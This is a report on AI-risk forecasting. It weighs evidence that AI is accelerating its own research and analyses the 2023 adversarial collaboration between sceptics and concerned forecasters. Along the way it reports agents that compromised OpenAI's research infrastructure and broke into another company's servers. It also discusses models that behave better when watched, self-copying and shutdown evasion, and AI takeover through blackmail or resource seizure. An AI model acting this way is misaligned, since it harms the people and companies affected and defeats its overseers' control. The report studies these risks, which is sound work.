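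Measuring the effect on research as a whole is much harder. METR (2026) explained in July that most tests of AI research skill have no human score to compare with, or only a limited one, and often use textbook problems that differ from work at the frontier. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task. Because it compared the two models only with each other, it does not show how much faster either makes a researcher who previously had no AI.

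In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

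We would expect an acceleration like this if AI were speeding up AI research. But gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it solved those problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on computing power it could not use well before. The acceleration coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described in those terms. If gw is right, the fall in loss is a delayed catch-up and should slow down again. The present data fit both explanations, but data from 2027 should help to decide between them.

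A faster fall in loss also doesn't mean an equally fast rise in capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

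Over a longer period, the evidence for acceleration is firmer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Models that reason before answering had improved two to three times as fast as the rest. This suggests that the main cause was a new training method, which human researchers developed before agents could do much research. In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. OpenAI's success rates have risen considerably since then, so his conclusion may no longer hold.

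This evidence strongly supports fast improvement and the early steps of the loop, but it does not yet show the later steps, in which AI takes over choosing experiments and progress multiplies.

### Adoption and physical work

AI adoption differs greatly inside and outside the AI companies. In January 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October $2,400 worth. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used $23,000 worth a day. By August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked.

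The best-known American figures on AI use across the economy come from 2024, when about 40% of adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers but agrees about the economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This evidence is about adoption, and it fits Kapoor and Narayanan's expectations well.

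Slow adoption of AI across the economy is weaker evidence against *AI 2027* than against a takeover that depends on people handing over farms, power stations and factories, which would take adoption on a huge scale. The feedback loop in *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research, needs rapid adoption only in the few companies that build the most advanced AI. The users there are programmers, mistakes rarely injure anyone, and no regulator has to approve a new tool. Employment statistics would therefore look normal in the early stages whether or not the loop was about to accelerate.

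Physical work is a further obstacle to such a takeover. AI still depends on human labour, and in the biology trials it helped novices far more at a computer than in the laboratory. That finding concerns what the systems can do, not how widely they are adopted. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligent planners will build a robot workforce quickly, and compares this with the Second World War, when car makers switched to building aircraft. That conversion took a few years and relied on millions of workers and existing factories. It shows that industry can change quickly when a government insists, but an AI attempting a similar conversion without people's consent could not count on the same help.

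### How fast people respond

The incidents of July 2026 tested how at least one company would respond. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to train them and restored it only with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. The response was fast, but it came after the agents had broken into another company's servers.

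The restrictions slowed work on one model more than they slowed research. In the week after 7 August, the computing power OpenAI gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but the company shifted chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. A pause that covers only the most dangerous model may therefore give safety teams less time than it appears to, because the company can make progress elsewhere and later apply it to that model.

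Some people inside AI companies want a slower pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November Pachocki proposed that each company set limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and published the company's loss curve. He agreed that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but warned that loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

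Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of these downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a strict limit on how low loss could go would at best halve the speed of progress. That would still double the time available for a response, but the limit would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

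Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. *AI 2027*'s writers, like Narayanan and Kapoor, support measures such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2026 that the American federal government had taken no concrete action on them. They also found little investment in resilience, on which their optimism depends, and blamed a political system in which too many people can block a decision. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remained poorly defended against cyber attack, while models that anyone could download were only months behind the best.

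## What happened when the two sides looked for their cruxes

People who disagree about AI risk can argue for months over points that would not change anyone's mind. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian training organisation, teaches a method for avoiding this called *double crux*. Each person lists their cruxes. The two then look for a claim on both lists that one believes and the other doubts. If they find one, they can investigate it instead of arguing about the main question. If not, each explains what their claims depend on, and they compare lists again.

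Suppose Ana tells Ben that AI is dangerous, and Ben disagrees. He asks what she thinks will happen and says that he, too, worries about terrorists using it. Ana says she means AI systems that act against everyone's wishes. Ben replies that companies test their systems and would catch a dangerous one before release. Ana asks what he would think if a system behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. Ben admits that this would worry him a great deal, and Ana admits that she would worry much less if systems behaved the same whether or not they thought anyone was watching.

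The two sides identified a double crux, which is whether independent testers will find by the end of 2028 that a leading AI model breaks its rules more often when it believes nobody is watching. Either answer should bring the two sides closer together, though it would not settle whether AI will kill everyone. Terrorism was not a double crux, because they already agreed about it.

The method works best when each person's opinion depends on a few claims they can name and the same claim matters to both. Neither condition held in 2023, when people on the two sides of the AI debate spent two months on a similar search.

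### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the search for cruxes after its 2022 tournament left AI experts and superforecasters far apart on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the resulting adversarial collaboration, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

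For this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count. AI would count as the cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. That could include a war or plague that AI made possible, so the main forecasts combine the independent threat with amplification.

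The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

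| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The debate may have contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that did not meet the study's definition, so that person may not have become more optimistic. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part in the debate, so the effect of the arguments is unknown.

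Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that few scholars who had taken part in one abandoned their original theory. Asked whether anybody had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about something deeper than AI.

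### Whether they understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, critics suggested that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The 2023 study gave participants much more time. At the end, they listed what they considered the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. Both groups reported that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, while concerned people think alignment is hard, progress is fast and developers have reasons to be careless.

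Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because each group left something important out of its account of the other's position. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument was that *survival* would require many things to go right. The sceptics' account did not include this. The sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone. A few concerned participants mentioned delays, but this was not among the main points in their group's account.

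These two omissions matter more than most because the groups differed greatly over timing and over whether survival or extinction needs explaining. People can accurately repeat most of an opponent's case and still miss the assumption that makes it persuasive to the opponent.

### Two lists with little in common

Learning by 2030 the answer to any of the questions they tested would not bring the two groups much closer together. One of the best questions, about whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap on average. This suggests that the groups don't disagree mainly about the near future. In 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* similarly agreed about much of the near future but not about whether controls would keep working.

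Arithmetic explains part of this result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that they will raise their estimate to 1% by 2030, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%. A firm sceptic must therefore think it unlikely that any news will change their mind much.

Apart from questions about their own peers' opinions, the two groups' lists of the five most informative questions had nothing in common. The concerned group's list included questions about a war between great powers and the discovery that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics' list included questions about progress towards a technology able to kill everyone and an AI system that swung an election without anyone telling it to.

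The difference is clearest in how a theoretical solution to alignment would affect each side's forecast. The median participant in each group saw a 5% chance that, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned side would accept such a solution. If that happened, the median concerned forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2%, but the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics' low estimates did not depend on such a breakthrough, so arguing with them about its prospects would not change those estimates.

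The concerned group, who mostly feared AI itself, thought that war between great powers would make an AI catastrophe more likely, perhaps because governments at war would take more risks with AI. Their median forecast would rise to 40% if two great powers declared war on each other and stayed at war for at least a year. People who see AI as an amplifier usually worry about the reverse, that AI will make war more likely.

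For both groups, the most informative question was whether people who already agreed with them would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly have treated such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than simply conforming. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said a change in those researchers' views would not affect their forecast at all. One, identified only as Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

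### Where the long-run forecasts differ

The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. They differed over what such AI would do. In a separate survey, participants forecast extinction from three causes.

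| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

These figures are the study's best evidence on whether the dispute is about AI as an independent threat. By a rough calculation that adds up medians, the concerned group attributed about 97% of the extinction risk to AI's own conduct, while the sceptics divided their tiny total evenly between AI's conduct and human misuse of AI. The sceptics put the chance that one kind of misuse would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100 at 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. The study's categories don't match the two positions exactly, because an AI system that started a nuclear war by mistake might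 count in the study as causing extinction unintentionally, while this report counts it as an amplifier.

In the survey, the groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

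The sceptics expected AI to be better than people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but did not expect it to dominate the world for another 350 years. They explained this gap partly by arguing that the remaining 5% of tasks might be important ones that still needed people, just as unusual situations on the road have delayed self-driving cars. They also expected AI to take longer to master physical skills than mental ones, and thought that people might build powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, because of its cost or by agreement. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. These reasons could justify a delay of decades, but a delay of centuries would require nearly all the obstacles to persist while AI works on removing them.

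Over a longer period, the two groups' forecasts are much closer together. The next table gives their forecasts of the chance that AI causes at least one of three bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
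| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected almost all the danger to come this century, while the sceptics expected most of it after 2200. The concerned group may have thought that humanity would either die out soon or learn to live with AI.

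This near-agreement is easy to exaggerate, because the groups had different outcomes in mind. The sceptics' three forecasts of extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of the 7.6% they gave to all bad outcomes in that period. The concerned group's extinction forecasts add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The forecasts for later centuries are also little more than guesses, because most of the evidence that anyone can forecast world events comes from questions that look no more than two years ahead.

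### Four sources of disagreement

From the forecasts and the debates, Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement.

One disagreement was over how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant area. Sceptics expected this to require new ideas, better robots and a long period of adoption. The concerned group thought developers could reach that point by combining and extending existing methods, and that AI would then speed up its own development. They also thought AI might not need robots, because it could bribe, blackmail or hire people.

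The groups also disagreed about how common dangerous goals would be. Blake, a sceptic (the report uses aliases), pointed out that nobody has tried to exterminate every cockroach on Earth, including those that never come near a house, and asked why an AI would bother to hunt down every human. Riley, from the concerned group, answered that people could die as a side effect of large building projects or because an AI wanted their resources. Blake's comparison is a good reply to someone who expects AI to hate us, but it doesn't address Riley's argument. Many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents, and this didn't require anyone to want them extinct.

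The two sides also disagreed about how hard it would remain to kill everyone. Claire, a sceptic, cited Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in the Canadian Arctic that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike mentioned the more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea who live off the land. Pascal, a concerned participant, replied that an AI might first win public support for a way of life that left very few people in remote places. But the groups would have remained far apart even if they had agreed about survivors. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

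Finally, they disagreed about how well society would respond. A sceptic called James compared humanity to an immune system, arguing that an early disaster caused by AI would provoke a reaction that made a worse one less likely. Concerned participants pointed to the near misses of the nuclear age and the slow response to climate change. James also found it paradoxical that his own forecast was low partly because other people were worried enough to work on the problem. If their work succeeds, their warnings will look exaggerated even though they may have prevented the disaster.

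All four cruxes bear on whether AI could become an independent threat and whether people could stop it. None is about how much AI would help a terrorist or worsen a war between states.

### Base rates and long arguments

The fourth explanation was that the groups differed in their general approach to forecasting. Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. The sceptics mostly started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group often started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside machines much smarter than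 they are.

A recorded call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how this can frustrate a search for cruxes. Wesley tried to find out which step of his argument Blake rejected. He asked whether Blake thought that AI far more intelligent than humans was unlikely this century, or that it would come but cause no great harm. Blake said he did not rule out either possibility. He thought present safeguards looked insufficient and did not know whether better ones would arrive in time. Wesley could not understand how someone with those opinions could put the risk at one in a thousand.

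The moderator suggested that Blake gave most of his probability to the countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people would be fine in nearly all of those, since humans would not be alive in most random arrangements of the universe's atoms. Blake said that looking for something that would change his mind was like "pinning jello to the wall".

Wesley identified a real weakness in Blake's position. If AI may well become far more capable than people and the safeguards may well fail, a risk of one in a thousand means some later step is very unlikely, and Blake did not say which. But Wesley's random universe is a poor starting point too. The future will develop from a world of eight billion people who want to stay alive, and past changes have not killed everyone. The two found no double crux on the call because Blake's forecast depended on a general expectation about complicated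 events, and Wesley did not ask about it.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the concerned side is forced to use long arguments. Nobody has ever built superintelligence, or a technology that could kill everyone, or a supply chain that runs without people. A sceptic can point to this record, but anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, step by step.

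A superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament accepted this explanation but did not think it helped the concerned side. The superforecaster wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that supporters of such an argument should trust it less if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The superforecaster added that these supporters have more reason to be biased, since they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

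Other commenters objected that the organisers had chosen these sceptics because they were sceptical, so their failure to change their minds proved little. The superforecaster answered that the 2022 tournament had not selected its superforecasters for scepticism, and further debate had not moved them either. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group added that even a sceptic with a low initial estimate could have raised it by a few points after finding flaws in their earlier thinking.

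The objectors are right about the 2023 sceptics, but the two exercises together are evidence that hearing the arguments doesn't persuade everyone. They are weaker evidence that the arguments are wrong, because the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that were resolved within months, and some of the concerned participants had equally good records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, so this record gives little reason to trust either group over the other.

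Suspicion of long arguments does not clearly favour the sceptics either. The calculations based on Carlsmith's six steps and on the four ways to survive showed that either outcome can be presented as the one that requires many things to happen. The superforecaster was more impressed by a short argument than by any long one. It holds that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, the agents could end up in charge, as stronger empires did in the colonial period. This is also an argument from base rates. The superforecaster admitted that it is weakened by the fact that colonised peoples, unlike the people creating these agents, did not design the powers that came to rule them.

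### How far to trust the study

Each group had eleven people, so the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and one or two people can move it. The organisers also picked participants who disagreed strongly. The study can therefore help explain why people disagree so strongly, but it does not show how common either opinion is among AI researchers or forecasters.

Another concern is that Open Philanthropy paid for the study and suggested some of the sceptics' reading, and its staff recommended or approved concerned participants. A panel of its researchers would also have decided whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk and might have hoped the study would persuade the sceptics. It did not, so the main result does not look like the product of the funder's influence. However, the choice of concerned participants may have affected which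 arguments the sceptics heard.

Many of the answers also depended on how long people thought about them. One question described a scenario in which AI caused two disasters before 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened, above the group's starting figure of 25%. When the organisers asked for a forecast that took about an hour, the answer was 17%, below the starting figure. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

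The study is also old by the standards of AI, since it began only weeks after GPT-4 was released. Participants forecast the probability that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a group of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This may not have changed many minds, because the median sceptic expected such a success to make almost no difference to the risk. But forecasts from spring 2023 are a poor guide to what the same 22 people would say now.

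A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The original report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's subtitle refers only to its "limits".

### Two cheaper ways to look for the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about common arguments for and against worrying about AI safety. Their answers clustered around two views, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent that they may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field suggested that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

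The 2023 collaboration gives some reason to doubt that this would change many minds. Its sceptics knew about instrumental convergence and had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, yet their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Field's result could also arise because people who find the subject far-fetched are less likely to read about it. But the two results are compatible, since an AI researcher who has never heard the arguments may be easier to persuade than a superforecaster who has already rejected them.

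*Why They Disagree*, a paper from December 2025, used podcast transcripts instead of recruiting participants. Language models extracted chains of reasoning from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which many prominent people have discussed AI. The paper sorted the premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. On existential risk, the speakers differed mainly about causes and hardly at all in their moral values. Some thought that designers can determine how a complex system behaves, while others expected unplanned behaviour to emerge.

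With this method, researchers can cover many hours of argument quickly, but they can't ask speakers what would change their minds. Podcast guests may repeat the arguments that work best with an audience, so a claim they make often may not be a crux. In the 2023 collaboration, participants could be asked directly, though they often struggled to answer. Researchers running a survey can ask everyone the same question, but they can't follow up on a puzzling reply as Wesley did with Blake.

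Despite these differences, all three studies suggest that the two sides disagree about whether people will be able to control AI. Field's experts disagreed about whether AI is a controllable tool, the podcast guests about whether its designers can determine its behaviour, and the forecasters about its goals and society's ability to respond. In the podcasts and the collaboration, the two sides also seemed to care about much the same things. Many of the 2023 sceptics considered their own low forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

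## Which evidence could settle the disagreement

People who disagree about extinction risk need a question that will resolve within a few years, because they can't wait to see whether extinction happens. The question must be worded clearly enough for both sides to accept the same answer, and that answer must change at least one person's forecast.

Many questions would not settle the disagreement. In the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group found this more informative than any question about 2030, but it could go unanswered for decades, and participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. A yes would make ten of them more worried about AI and eight less worried, and it would not change how worried the other four were. Some thought such growth would show that people can control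 very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

Another question was whether peer-reviewed papers would contain at least four examples of AI models "independently demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals", such as gathering resources. Wesley, from the concerned group, said his forecast depended so heavily on who judged the examples that it was "essentially meaningless". Loose wording can also hide a disagreement. If the question is only whether an AI will resist shutdown, a concerned person may picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless laboratory result that technically fits.

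An alarming event is a poor test if it is very unlikely. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance, so sceptics will probably learn almost nothing from the question. Some popular topics of debate were even worse tests, because the median forecast in both groups would stay the same whether or not the American economy grows by 4% a year or the government requires tests before companies release AI.

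### Two measures

*Value of information* is how much learning the answer to a question should change one person's forecast, on average. Suppose a person puts the risk at *r* and the chance of some event at *c*. The person would raise or lower the risk to *r*₁ if the event happened and to *r*₀ if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues use this formula:

value of information = *c* × *D*(*r*₁, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*r*₀, *r*)

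*D* measures the distance between two forecasts. It is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*x*, *y*) = *x* log(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*))

The logarithms are to base 10. *D* is zero when the two forecasts are equal and grows as they move apart. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than its size in percentage points suggests, because the risk has doubled. The study also gives each result as a percentage of the score for the most informative question possible, which is whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

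*Value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If one puts the risk at *a* and the other at *b*, their disagreement is

*G* = *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*)

This equals the difference between *a* and *b* multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, so it takes account of both the gap in points and the gap in proportion. The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

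value of discrimination = *G* − [*k* × *G*₁ + (1 − *k*) × *G*₀]

*G*₁ is their disagreement if the event happens, and *G*₀ is their disagreement if it does not. The two people may not agree on how likely the event is, so *k* combines their probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. Learning whether the event happens should reduce their disagreement if the result is positive and increase it if the result is negative.

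### An invented example

A concerned person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20% and the chance of some event happening by 2030 at 60%. If the event happens, she will raise her forecast to 24%. Her current forecast must equal the average of her two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, so she must lower it to 14% if the event does not happen (0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 14% = 20%). A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of the event at 20%. He will raise his forecast to 0.4% if it happens and lower it to 0.05% if it does not.

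| | Now | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person's forecast | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Sceptic's forecast | 0.12% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 23.6 | about 14 |
| Concerned forecast divided by sceptic's | 167 | 60 | 280 |
| Disagreement *G* | 0.461 | 0.447 | 0.350 |

If the event happens, both people become more worried, but the gap between their forecasts widens by almost four points. The sceptic's forecast more than triples, but it started so low that it rises by only 0.28 points. The concerned person's forecast rises by four points, a much smaller proportional change. A positive result can therefore widen the gap even when both sides agree that it is bad news. Measured as a ratio, however, the forecasts move much closer together, from hers being 167 times his to 60 times his. *G* combines the two effects and falls slightly.

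The compromise probability of the event is 38%. The disagreement would be 0.447 if the event happens and 0.350 if it doesn't, so the expected disagreement is 0.38 × 0.447 + 0.62 × 0.350, or 0.387. This is about 0.074 less than the present disagreement, a 16% reduction. The size of that reduction, 0.074, is the value of discrimination.

The question's value of information is 0.0034 for the concerned person and 0.00027 for the sceptic, so it is about thirteen times as high for her. As a share of each person's maximum, however, it is 1.6% for her and 6.6% for him. The sceptic is already nearly certain, so he has little left to learn, and he would learn a larger share of it from the answer to this question.

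### What the best real question would achieve

The strongest question for narrowing disagreement in the 2023 study was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question would narrow their disagreement most.

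Blake and Yael, the pair in the middle of the ranking, were 22.7 points apart. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and would hardly change that after either answer. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% after a yes and lower it to 19.4% after a no. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the pair's disagreement by 5.35%, and reported this as a fall of about 1.2 points, to 21.48. They seem to have applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, a fall of one point, so the gap barely closes on either calculation.

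As in the invented example, a yes would widen this pair's gap, to about 30 points. A no would narrow it, because Yael would be reassured that several more years of progress had passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. The concerned participants disagreed about how to react to a yes. Some would worry more because AI was advancing faster than they had thought, while others would worry less because evaluators had caught the problem in time.

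The effect is so small partly because it is measured in percentage points. If two people give an event the same probability, they should expect the answer to leave the gap between their forecasts unchanged on average, as long as the more worried person stays the more worried one. This is because each person's forecast is already an average of the two forecasts they might end up with. The answer can narrow the gap on average only if the two disagree about how likely the event is and at least one of them would change their forecast a good deal. Yael gave the event a 31.5% chance, about nine points above the pair's compromise of 22%. Her forecast would differ by eleven points depending on the answer, and 9% of eleven points is about one point, which is nearly the whole effect.

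A question can resolve far more of a disagreement when people disagree about the near future but agree about what it would mean. In an example from the study, Alice is 99% sure that people will develop artificial general intelligence and Bob is 99% sure that they won't, but both put the risk at 60% if it is developed. Learning who is right should remove about 40% of their disagreement. The groups in the study, by contrast, expected AI to become very capable but disagreed about what would happen next.

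The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that people who disagree deeply will seldom find one question that settles much, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. Several answers together might do more, but the study did not ask participants how they would react to combinations of events. The LessWrong post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently. It suggests breaking up the problem the way the other person does and filling in one's own probabilities, which may reveal a disagreement that neither person's list of questions covers.

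The study's forecasts also give the two groups an opportunity to bet. The sceptics put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. The median value of information, which measures how much the sceptics would learn from the result, is about 120 times as high when calculated with the concerned group's probability instead of the sceptics' own. In effect, the concerned group expects the sceptics to be much more surprised than the sceptics themselves expect. A sceptic who is confident that no evaluator will find these abilities should be willing to bet on it, and both sides would know the result by 2031.

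### Asking experts for better questions

The weak result might reflect the choice of questions rather than the dispute itself. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named reasonably likely events that would change that probability a lot. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so the possibilities formed a branching tree. The team turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their forecasts.

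The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively, which scored 6.3% of the maximum. Next, at 3.6%, was whether automated systems would deprive many people of basic powers by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Lower-scoring questions were whether AI developers would have to disable a power-seeking system by 2050 (1.6%) and whether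 pathogens able to cause extinction would be feasible by 2030 (1.4%). The best popular question scored 0.28%.

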